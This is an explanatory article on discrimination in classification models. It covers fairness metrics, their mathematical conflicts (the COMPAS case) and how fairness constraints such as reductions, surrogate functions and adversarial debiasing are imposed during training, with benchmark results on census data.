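# Fairness constraints, algorithmic audits and inclusive training data as remedies for discriminatory models

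## What makes a model discriminatory, and how is that measured?

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software that makes or informs decisions about people puts one social group at an unjustified disadvantage. Employers use such software to screen job applicants, lenders to approve loans, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems use a statistical model that developers fit to records of past cases. Such a model can predict well on average but poorly for one race, sex or age group, even if nobody intended it.

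Common remedies include fairness constraints, which limit the gap between groups during training; corrections to a finished model's outputs; audits of how a system behaves; and training data that represents more people. Whether any of them helps depends on where the inequality came from and how it is measured, since common measures can give conflicting results for the same decisions.

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, as when an employer deducts points from every woman's score. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group (people who share such a characteristic) without adequate justification. An employer who requires a strength test for a desk job, and so turns away most women, risks liability for disparate impact even without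 ill will.

### From features to a decision

The models at issue are mostly classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "interview" and "reject". A developer starts with past cases. Each case has features, the facts available at the time of the decision (work history, a test result, a postcode), and a label, the outcome somebody recorded (a supervisor's rating, a repaid loan). During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, on average over all the cases. The finished model turns a new applicant's features into a score, often an estimate between 0 and 1 of the applicant's chance of having the outcome of interest.

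To turn a score R into a decision, somebody has to set a cut-off t, so that an applicant gets an interview when R > t. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe the trade-off this involves, in which a lower cut-off usually means accepting more suitable people but also more unsuitable ones. Training does not determine the right cut-off, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and for whom.

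### Four places where a disparity can enter

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, tell a story about two co-workers. An engineer building a smile detector notices that it misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects many more pictures of women, and its performance on women improves. Her colleague trains a model on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, and it seldom predicts that a woman will be suitable. He also collects many more examples of women, but the model's behaviour does not change. More data helped the smile detector because it had too few examples of women, but it could not help the hiring model because the ratings themselves were wrong.

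**Under-representation** means that the training data holds too few cases from a group for the model to predict it well. Training minimises average error, and mistakes confined to a small group add little to that average. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a sample that mirrors the population will probably give a less reliable model for a group that makes up 5% of that population. Often the sample does not mirror the population. Data from smartphone apps leaves out poorer and older people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, about 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did worse on pictures of bridegrooms from Pakistan or India than on those from North America and Western Europe.

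**Label bias** means that recorded outcomes misstate the truth more for one group than for another. It arises because developers often can't observe what they want to predict, so they use a proxy, such as arrests for crime or prescribed pain medication for a patient's pain. If assessors rated women below their real ability, a model that reproduces the ratings perfectly will reproduce the error too. More data of the same sort only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

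A proxy is a feature that carries information about group membership without naming it, such as a postcode in a segregated city. Because of proxies, a model can usually recover race or sex even when those attributes are deleted from the data, so Hardt and colleagues call this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", ineffective. Deleting the proxies as well can remove legitimate information. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that a feature such as education may correlate with gender and also be relevant to the task.

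The same model can produce a small or large gap depending on where its users place the cut-off. If many members of a group have scores just under the line, a slight change in the cut-off admits or excludes many of them at once. The setting also matters. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data that represents Boston being used for decisions in Indianapolis. They also mention that judges may interpret a risk score in ways its developers never modelled.

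These four faults overlap, and a single application may have all of them. Suresh and Guttag's list has six entries, including two that fit awkwardly under the headings above. The first is that one model may have to serve groups for whom the same features mean different things, as when men and women with the same disease show different symptoms. The second is that the data may be complete and accurate while the world it describes is objectionable. In 2018, for example, women led 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, but better sampling cannot settle whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women. How much harm each fault does in practice varies with the task and has to be measured.

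### One table of counts

To see what the measures capture, suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job, and that it later becomes known who could really have done it. Call those people qualified. A classifier accepts some applicants and rejects the rest:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted (true positives) | 350 | 140 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives) | 150 | 60 |
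| Unqualified but accepted (false positives) | 150 | 60 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 350 | 740 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome, which here is being qualified. It is 50% in group A (500 of 1,000) and 20% in group B (200 of 1,000).

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the classifier accepts. It is 350 out of 500 in group A and 140 out of 200 in group B, so 70% in both. The remaining 30% is the false negative rate (FNR). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of *unqualified* people whom the classifier accepts. It is 150 out of 500 (30%) in group A and 60 out of 800 (7.5%) in group B.

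The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, 50% for A and 20% for B. These rates equal the base rates only by coincidence. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of accepted people who are qualified, which is again 70% in both groups (350 of 500 in A and 140 of 200 in B).

Each of the standard fairness criteria requires one or two of these rates to be equal across groups.

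| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 50% | 20% | No |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | True and false positive rates | 70% and 30% | 70% and 7.5% | No |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% | Yes |

The same 2,000 decisions therefore meet two of the criteria and break the other two. An employer could truthfully say that qualified applicants have the same chance of being accepted in both groups, and that accepted applicants are equally likely to succeed. A critic could also truthfully say that group A gets two and a half times as many jobs per applicant, and that its unqualified applicants are accepted four times as often as the other group's.

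There is a serious case for each criterion. Demographic parity needs no information about who was really qualified, which is an advantage where nobody trusts the records. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, so long as the percentages matched. They also object that it would rule out a flawless classifier, since accepting exactly the 500 and 200 qualified people in the table would mean selecting 50% of one group and 20% of the other. They prefer equalised odds or the weaker criterion of equal opportunity, both of which a flawless classifier satisfies. They argue that these criteria also shift the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. The case for predictive parity is that a positive decision should mean the same thing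 for everyone. If accepted members of group B failed more often, employers would have an incentive to give less weight to a group B member's acceptance.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers have long used a cruder measure, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In the table the ratio is 20/50, or 0.4. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. The rule comes from guidelines adopted in 1978 by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, and other federal agencies. The guidelines' future is doubtful. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026),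 and a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) applied the four-fifths rule to a personality test scored by an algorithm. In its example, 48 of 80 White applicants advance, as do 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5, and the gap counts as substantial because the ratio is below 0.8. But the EEOC added that this is "merely a rule of thumb" and that it might not accept a passing ratio as proof that a procedure is lawful.

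The exceptions in the regulation (EEOC, 2024) are the reason for the caution. A smaller difference may still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool atypical.

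These exceptions matter because the ratio alone can mislead. Suppose the most selected group has a selection rate of 50%, and only six people apply from another group. If three of them are selected, the ratio is 1. If two are selected, it is 0.67 and the employer fails because of one person's result. Now suppose each group has 10,000 applicants, with selection rates of 50% and 41%. The ratio is 0.82 and the employer passes, although 900 fewer people from the second group were selected and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The ratio can also hide large differences in rejection rates when an employer accepts nearly everyone. With selection rates of 96% and 80%, it is 0.83, yet the second group is rejected five times as often.

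The problem grows when an analyst looks at groups defined by several characteristics, such as older Asian women, because these groups are smaller. Ferrara found that fixed thresholds often flag gaps in such small groups that are essentially noise, while they miss significant disparities in larger ones. He proposes instead a statistical test whose form depends on the size of the group. For some groups the result is inconclusive, which seems right when there are only six applicants.

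### Why the measures conflict

It would be natural to hope that a good enough developer could satisfy all the criteria in the table at once. In general this is impossible, and the proof needs only school algebra. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that for any classifier and any group with base rate p,

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR).

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN are qualified, and the classifier accepts a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives. The ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so there are pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p)N, cancels N and gives the false positive rate.

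If PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, as in the table, the last two factors come to (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 0.3 for everybody, and only p/(1 − p) differs. At a base rate of 50%, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the false positive rate is 30%. At a base rate of 20%, they are 0.25 and 7.5%. So when base rates differ, a developer who equalizes PPV and FNR cannot also equalize the false positive rates.

The developer could instead insist on equalised odds, raising group B's false positive rate to 30% while keeping its true positive rate at 70%. The classifier would then accept 140 qualified and 240 unqualified people from B, so only 37% of B's accepted applicants would be qualified, against 70% of A's. The impact ratio would rise to 0.76, which still fails the four-fifths rule. Demographic parity at A's acceptance rate would mean accepting 500 people from B, of whom at most 200 could be qualified. Parity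 at B's original rate would mean accepting only 200 people from A and turning away at least 300 who were qualified.

Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found both claims correct. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at the cut-offs that mattered and had unequal error rates throughout. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white ones. If PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, the equation shows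 that this difference in base rates alone makes the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who did reoffend, which widens the gap.

Unlike in the hiring example, a positive prediction here harms the person, so the group with the higher false positive rate is worse off. Chouldechova calculated the size of this disadvantage for a simple policy that gives defendants rated low-risk the minimum penalty and those rated high-risk the maximum. Among people who would never reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the two penalties. If the false positive rates are 30% and 7.5% and the penalties differ by a year, such people in the first group would serve on average about twelve weeks more than those in the second.

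Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores before anyone applies a cut-off. Scores can meet three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first condition, calibration within groups, requires that in each group 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same for people who do not have the outcome.

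The hiring example shows why. Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y that of qualified people. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. This gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for group A and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions, including the useless one of giving everybody the same score.

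Neither exception helps much in practice, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold even approximately only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Replacing the software with people doesn't help either, since the theorem applies however the scores are produced. Chouldechova's equation, unlike the theorem about scores, does allow one more narrow exception. A classifier with no false positives has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, and its false negative rates can then be equal too. An employer might approach this by accepting only the surest candidates, but would then reject many good ones.

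The algebra shows that a developer cannot achieve equality on every measure while recorded base rates differ. It does not show that a gap between groups is acceptable, or that every gap is inevitable. A model trained on too few examples of women may have higher error rates for women than the base rates require, and better data could reduce those errors without making the model worse elsewhere.

### What the measures take for granted

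Every criterion in the table except demographic parity relies on the recorded labels being correct. Suppose that 300 people in group B were qualified, but biased assessors recorded only 200 of them as qualified, and the employer accepted 20 of the 100 they overlooked. The true positive rate for B would then be 160 out of 300, or 53%, while the records would still show 70%. The employer would appear to satisfy equal opportunity while violating it. Similarly, reoffending in the COMPAS dispute meant a new arrest, so the difference between 51% and 39% may partly reflect whom the police arrest.

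A second limit is that a gap in selection rates does not by itself show whether it came from a proxy, a biased label or a real difference in qualifications. Hardt and colleagues call their fairness criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of group, outcome and prediction. They proved that situations with different causal structures, which people might judge quite differently, can produce identical statistics.

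Equal figures can also mislead. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical apart from their group and who both get the loan. The model counts debt more heavily against one and gives more weight to income in favour of the other. Ferrara describes the same thing at the level of groups. A model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel and selection rates are equal. It is debatable whether this wrongs anyone when the decisions agree, but a change in the applicants or the cut-off could stop the effects from cancelling and make the outcomes unequal.

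### Where the remedies act

Developers can intervene in a model at several stages, and the stage they choose limits which faults they can fix. Before training, they can collect data from more people or give more weight to existing examples from a small group. Both methods address under-representation directly, but they leave label bias in place unless somebody also corrects the labels.

During training, developers can impose a fairness constraint, so the algorithm searches for the most accurate model whose gap between groups stays under a set limit. They have to choose which gap to limit, and that choice raises the conflicts described above.

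Users of a trained model can change its outputs or cut-offs without retraining it, which is known as post-processing. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method derives a new decision rule using only scores, group membership and recorded outcomes for a sample of people. Because it doesn't use the features, it is practical for a firm that bought its model from somebody else. However, the rule may apply different cut-offs to different groups, which raises the question of disparate treatment.

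A bias audit is a structured test of whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups, and it can be done by outsiders. An auditor without access to the training data or the model can still compute selection rates from the decisions alone. Computing error rates requires knowing who was qualified, which is usually not recorded for rejected applicants. An audit does not change the model, so any repair has to come from the people who control its data, training or use.

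## How does a fairness constraint work during training?

Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest average loss, where loss measures how far each prediction lies from the recorded label. A fairness constraint adds a limit on the gap between groups. If θ stands for the numbers inside the model, the problem becomes

minimise L(θ) subject to |gap(θ)| ≤ ε.

Here L(θ) is the average loss over the training data, and gap(θ) is the difference between the groups in the chosen rate, such as the selection rate. The limit ε might be 0.05, which is five percentage points.

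Developers can also swap the objective and the constraint. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) propose making the gap as small as possible while keeping the loss within a chosen percentage of the lowest attainable. They had in mind employers who can justify some disparate impact by business necessity but must keep it to a minimum.

### A price on the gap

Most training algorithms minimise a single quantity and have no means of obeying a side condition. The usual way out is the Lagrangian, which adds the condition to the quantity:

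L(θ) + λ(|gap(θ)| − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the number of points added to the total for each point of gap above the limit. Suppose a developer has only three models to choose from and sets a limit of 5 points. The last three columns give each model's total, which is its error plus λ times its excess over the limit.

| | Error (%) | Gap (points) | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.5 |
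|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Model 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13.4 | 15.5 |
| Model 3 | 15 | 4 | 15 | 14.8 | 14.5 |

When the penalty weight λ is 0, Model 1 has the lowest total. At 0.2, Model 2 has the lowest total, but its gap still exceeds the limit, so λ has to rise again. At 0.5, Model 3 has the lowest total, and its gap is within the limit. A training program adjusts λ in small steps, raising it while the gap exceeds the limit and lowering it (never below zero) when the gap is under the limit.

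In a simpler method, the penalty, the developer chooses λ before training starts and keeps it fixed. The developer doesn't know what gap that λ will produce, and may have to train several times to find out.

A random mixture of models can have a lower expected error than any single model that meets the limit. In the example, Models 2 and 3 tie at λ = 0.375. If the developer uses Model 2 for a random eighth of applicants and Model 3 for everybody else, the expected gap is exactly 5 points and the expected error is 14.6%, which is lower than with Model 3 alone.

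### The reductions method

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues built a general method on this idea. It reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary ones, so a developer can add the fairness procedure around an existing learning algorithm. They describe the search as a game between two players, both parts of the same program. One picks a classifier, and the other sets the multipliers. For demographic parity, a round goes as follows.

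1. The program sets two multipliers for each group, one for a selection rate too far above the overall rate and one for a selection rate too far below it.
2. It turns the multipliers into a cost of accepting and a cost of rejecting each person in the training data. An ordinary learning algorithm then finds the classifier with the lowest total cost.
3. The program measures that classifier's selection rates and raises the multipliers for the limits it broke.
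4. It repeats the round until neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by changing its choice. The result is a mixture of all the classifiers found so far, each with an equal share.

The update in step 3 is called exponentiated gradient. Each limit's multiplier has a running score s, which starts at zero. After every round, the program multiplies the amount by which the classifier exceeded the limit by a step size η and adds the result to s. This amount is negative if the classifier was under the limit. The new multiplier is B·exp(s) / (1 + the sum of exp(s) over all the limits), where B caps the total of the multipliers.

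The job applicants from the previous section, 1,000 in each group, can illustrate one round. All the scores start at zero, so the multipliers are equal and cancel out, and the first classifier is the ordinary one. It accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B, or 35% overall. The limit in this example is one point either side of the overall rate, with η = 2 and B = 1. Group A is 15 points above the overall rate, 14 more than the limit allows, so the score for "A too high" becomes 0.28. The limit on "A too low" has 16 points of slack, so its score becomes −0.32. The two multipliers are then 0.26 and 0.14. Their difference before rounding, 0.117, is the net penalty on group A, and by symmetry the net penalty on group B is −0.117.

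In Agarwal and colleagues' formula, the added penalty for accepting someone is their group's net multiplier divided by the group's share of the data, minus the sum of the net multipliers. Here that sum is zero and each group makes up half the data, so the penalty rises by 0.23 for accepting a member of A and falls by 0.23 for accepting a member of B. The learning algorithm weights each example by the difference between the penalties for accepting and rejecting that person.

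| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | Correct answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 1 | 0.23 | Accept | 0.77 |
| A, unqualified | 0 | 1.23 | Reject | 1.23 |
| B, qualified | 1 | −0.23 | Accept | 1.23 |
| B, unqualified | 0 | 0.77 | Reject | 0.77 |

Rejecting a qualified member of B now counts 1.6 times as much as rejecting a qualified member of A. If the features reveal which group an applicant belongs to, the policy with the lowest weighted error accepts members of A whose chance of being qualified is above 62% and members of B whose chance is above 38%. Suppose the second classifier accepts 44% of A and 30% of B. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 14 but is still too large, so the extra penalty rises from 0.23 to 0.33 for the third round. If a later classifier overshoots, the extra penalty is reduced.

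With a larger B, the extra cost can exceed 1, which changes the correct answer in the last row of the table to "accept". The algorithm then trains on examples that label members of B as suitable although the records list them as unqualified. A developer may want this if the records are biased, but if the records are accurate, these labels are deliberate errors.

The method requires each person's group membership during training but not when the classifier assesses a new applicant. It covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, but not predictive parity, because that criterion concerns the people the classifier accepts, and this set changes whenever the classifier does. A developer can impose several criteria together, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become meaningless if the criteria contradict one another.

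Two applicants with identical files may get different answers because the program randomly drew different classifiers for them, which would be hard to explain to the one who lost. Agarwal and colleagues offer an alternative that produces a single model by trying a grid of penalty weights for the constraints and keeping the best result. This search has only one weight to vary for demographic parity with two groups, but six for equalised odds with four groups, which they found took too much computation to be practical. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), a paper on related methods, keeps the randomness but limits it with a procedure whose final mixture contains at most one more model than there are constraints.

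Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupation. They trained models on three quarters of each data set and measured the gap on the rest. The method cut the gap substantially there, mostly with little loss of accuracy.

### Why rates are hard to optimise

The reductions method trains a new model in every round. The software toolkit AIF360 still includes it as *ExponentiatedGradientReduction*, and the documentation gives defaults of up to 50 rounds and an allowed fairness constraint violation of 0.01. Fifty rounds take little computation for a small model but a lot for a large neural network, so many researchers have tried to build the constraint into a single training run.

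Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step the program computes how a slight change to each number in the model would affect the loss, then adjusts all the numbers to lower it. This requires a quantity that responds to small changes, and a selection rate does not. If the cut-off is 0.5 and an applicant's score moves from 0.42 to 0.47, the applicant is still rejected and the rate stays the same. If the score moves from 0.499 to 0.501, the applicant is accepted and the rate jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives gradient descent no direction. Zafar and colleagues add that the ratio of two selection rates is not convex. A convex function has a single valley, so a program that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom, but on a non-convex function it can get stuck at a higher point.

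One response is to accept the jumps and search the possible models exactly, with the solvers that engineers use for scheduling and routing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reviews such methods. Unlike gradient methods, these exact methods can prove that no better model exists, but they scale poorly to large problems.

### Smooth stand-ins for a rate

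Most single-run methods replace the rate with something smooth. Zafar and colleagues use the covariance between group membership and the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive for accepted applicants and negative for rejected ones. If z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, z̄ is the average of z, and d is the distance, the constraint is

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ ≤ c.

For a linear model, this constraint is convex and adds little computation to training. The covariance is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average distances, so a covariance of zero means the averages are equal. Zafar and colleagues found that a tighter limit c brought the selection rates closer together on data about incomes and bank customers. They say they only observed this link and could not derive it.

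A model can satisfy the covariance constraint and still accept two groups at very different rates. In a small example, group A has five applicants 1 unit above the decision boundary and five 1 unit below it, while group B has one applicant 9 units above and nine 1 unit below. The average signed distance from the boundary is 0 in both groups, so the covariance is 0 and the constraint is satisfied. Yet the model accepts half of group A and a tenth of group B, an impact ratio of 0.2.

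Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* that such outlying cases made up 7.6% of a standard income data set, 5.1% of the COMPAS data and 0.8% of the bank data. Nearly all of them were on the accepted side.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, point out a second fault. Moving the boundary by the same amount for everyone leaves the covariance unchanged, because both averages shift together. In the example, the covariance stays at 0 whether the boundary shifts 1.5 units in the applicants' favour, which would accept all twenty people, or 2 units against them, which would accept only the outlier in group B.

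The problem is worse with flexible models, which can satisfy the limit on the average by moving a few people far from the boundary without changing anyone else's decision. When Lohaus and colleagues trained a flexible classifier on 1,000 people from the income data, tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the real gap unless they also forced the model to be simple.

*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), also by Zafar's team, extends the covariance to error rates by computing it only over people whom the model misclassifies. The constraint is no longer convex, so even this stand-in is hard to optimise.

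The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, is a closer substitute for a rate than the covariance is. It turns a large positive distance into a number near 1 and a large negative distance into a number near 0, so an outlier 9 units above the boundary counts as about one accepted person instead of nine. Yao and colleagues make the curve steeper to bring it nearer to a true yes or no, but this can reduce the slope that gradient descent uses. For someone 1 unit above the boundary, the ordinary curve gives 0.73 and one five times as steep gives 0.99, but the slope at that point falls to about a sixth of its original value. In their tests on the income, bank and COMPAS data, the adjusted curve generally left smaller and more stable gaps than the covariance did. More recently, *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) uses bounded curves of this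 kind to set hard limits on unfairness.

Other methods use the smooth stand-in only to adjust the model, and set the penalty weight from the real selection rates. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes a method that updates the weight during training. If the stand-in shows no gap but the real gap is 40 points, the weight keeps rising. Lohaus and colleagues do something similar by training at different values of λ and searching for one at which the real gap is close to zero. These methods are less likely to miss a real gap than those that rely on the stand-in alone, but a higher weight helps only if reducing the gap in the stand-in also tends to reduce the real one.

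### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses a second network instead of a formula for the gap. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train a predictor, which estimates the outcome, together with an adversary, which estimates a person's group from the predictor's output. If the output carries no information about the group, the adversary can do no better than guess from the groups' sizes.

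The adversary's inputs and training data determine which fairness criterion the method enforces. For demographic parity, the developer gives the adversary only the prediction. For equalised odds, the developer also gives it the true label, so the prediction helps it identify a person's group only if the prediction contains information about the group that the label does not. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on data from qualified people.

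At every step, training adjusts the adversary to improve its guesses. For the predictor, it starts with the change that would most improve the prediction, removes any part of that change that would help the adversary, and adds a change that makes the adversary's guesses worse. A setting α controls the size of this added change.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with artificial data in which group membership r and a noisy measurement u both help to predict the outcome. An ordinary model gave r and u a weight of 0.7 each. After adversarial training, the weights were 0.6 for u and −0.6 for r. The model still used group membership, but in the opposite direction, to cancel the information about the group that u carries. On the income data, the method brought men's and women's rates for both types of error to within about one percentage point of each other.

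Zhang and colleagues' proof that the method reaches the chosen criterion assumes that both networks converge, that the adversary is the best possible, and that the loss has a mathematically convenient shape. They concede that most neural networks do not meet these assumptions. An adversary's failure to predict the group is therefore only weak evidence that the model meets the criterion. The output may carry no information about the group, or the adversary may have been too small or poorly trained to find it. Measuring the actual rates for each group after training shows whether the criterion is met.

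### A test on census data

Until recently, there was no fair comparison of the many methods for constrained training of neural networks. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) provided one in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using data from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census survey.

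The first experiment used the records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma, whom the researchers divided into white and non-white. Of the white group, 30.8% earned more than the threshold, compared with 20.7% of the non-white group. The researchers removed race from the features and trained a small network on 80% of the people, keeping 10% to tune the settings and 10% for the final test. The constraint required the average loss of the two groups to differ by no more than 0.005. They chose loss instead of a rate because loss changes smoothly.

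They compared four constrained algorithms with ordinary training and with a fixed penalty:

- The augmented Lagrangian adds a charge for the square of the violation to the usual price, so large violations cost disproportionately more.
- A smoothed version also discourages the model from moving far in one step.
- Switching Subgradient checks the constraint on a small sample at each step. If the limit holds, it lowers the loss, and otherwise it lowers the gap.
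- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that reduces the loss without breaking the limit much.

All four met the constraint on the training data to some extent. The table shows the effect on the rates, in percentage points averaged over ten runs. Kliachkin and colleagues report each group's distance from the average of the two, which is half the gap, so the figures here are double theirs. The error-rate gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

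| Method | Selection-rate gap, training data | Selection-rate gap, unseen data | Error-rate gap, training data | Error-rate gap, unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.0 | 19.6 | 24.8 | 31.0 |
| Fixed penalty | 18.2 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 16.6 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 14.8 | 16.6 | 18.2 | 21.6 |
| Switching Subgradient | 19.2 | 20.6 | 27.8 | 33.6 |
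| Stochastic Ghost | 16.4 | 17.2 | 20.6 | 24.6 |

Every method had a larger error-rate gap on unseen people. The two Lagrangian methods did best overall, with a moderate loss of accuracy, but even they left large gaps. One reason is that the constraint limited the difference in average loss between the groups, rather than the gaps themselves. Equal average loss means that predictions are about equally good for both groups, but a model can still select far more people from one of them. Switching Subgradient kept closest to the limit on loss, yet its selection-rate gap was no smaller than with no constraint.

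The plain augmented Lagrangian also produced an unexpectedly large test disparity on a measure related to predictive parity, which compares how often positive and negative predictions are right in each group. The disparity was 0.057 on the training data and 0.221 on the test data, whereas ordinary training had about 0.06 on both. The constraint did not cover this measure, so training did nothing to limit the disparity.

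The second experiment divided people in Virginia into five groups by marital status and required each group's loss to stay within 0.05 of the average across groups. Ordinary training exceeded the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Training with a penalty met every limit on the training data but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. The three constrained algorithms tested here stayed roughly within the limits, and Kliachkin and colleagues judged their overall performance comparable to the penalty's.

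The main advantage of constraints here was less trial and error. A developer who uses a penalty instead has to train the model repeatedly to find the right weight for it. On the data set aside for tuning, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the violation from 0.030 to 0.001, and raising it to 0.5 removed the violation but increased the loss further.

The experiment trained a small network on a laptop for one prediction task in two states, so the ranking of the algorithms may not hold elsewhere. The more general finding is that constrained training of neural networks has no standard method, and no algorithm has a proof that covers the whole problem. The smoothed Lagrangian, for example, comes from work on linear constraints, but the constraints here are nonlinear. Kliachkin and colleagues used it because they found no algorithm designed for their problem.

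### What the limit guarantees

The firmest guarantee is for the training data, where Agarwal and colleagues prove that their mixture exceeds the limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. Here ν is the tolerance at which the program stops and B is the cap on the multipliers. The cap of 1 in the worked example would guarantee nothing, since the permitted excess would be more than 100 percentage points. A cap of 100 reduces it to about one point, but with ν = 0.01 and two groups, the proof then allows for up to 2.6 billion rounds. Real programs stop far earlier, and a program that runs out of rounds returns a model whether or not it meets the limit, so developers should measure the gap in the model they get.

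For new people from the same population, a further statistical margin applies. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people in the group, so halving it takes four times as many people. For demographic parity, the margin depends on the size of the smaller group, but for equalised odds it depends on the number of people in that group with a given label, which can be much smaller. In the hiring example, group B has 1,000 applicants, but only 200 are qualified. Even for a classifier chosen in advance, a true positive rate of 70% measured on 200 people has a margin of about six points either way. Training widens the margin because it selects the model that performs best on those particular people. A one-point limit is therefore much more precise than a sample of this size can support.

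The guarantee also covers only the groups the developer names. A model can satisfy one limit for women and another for Black applicants and still reject most Black women. Adding every combination soon becomes impossible, since each new group is smaller and has a wider margin of error. Kliachkin and colleagues' software can define up to 5.7 billion groups from the census data, many more than the population of the United States.

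Meeting the constraint in training does not guarantee that the model will meet it for a different population, because the gap in acceptance rates depends on the people as well as on the model. Suppose a model accepts 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones, whatever their group. In the city where the developer trained it, half of each group has experience, so it accepts 40% of both and the gap is zero. In another city, half of group A has experience but only a quarter of group B does. The same model now accepts 40% of A and 30% of B, and the impact ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule.

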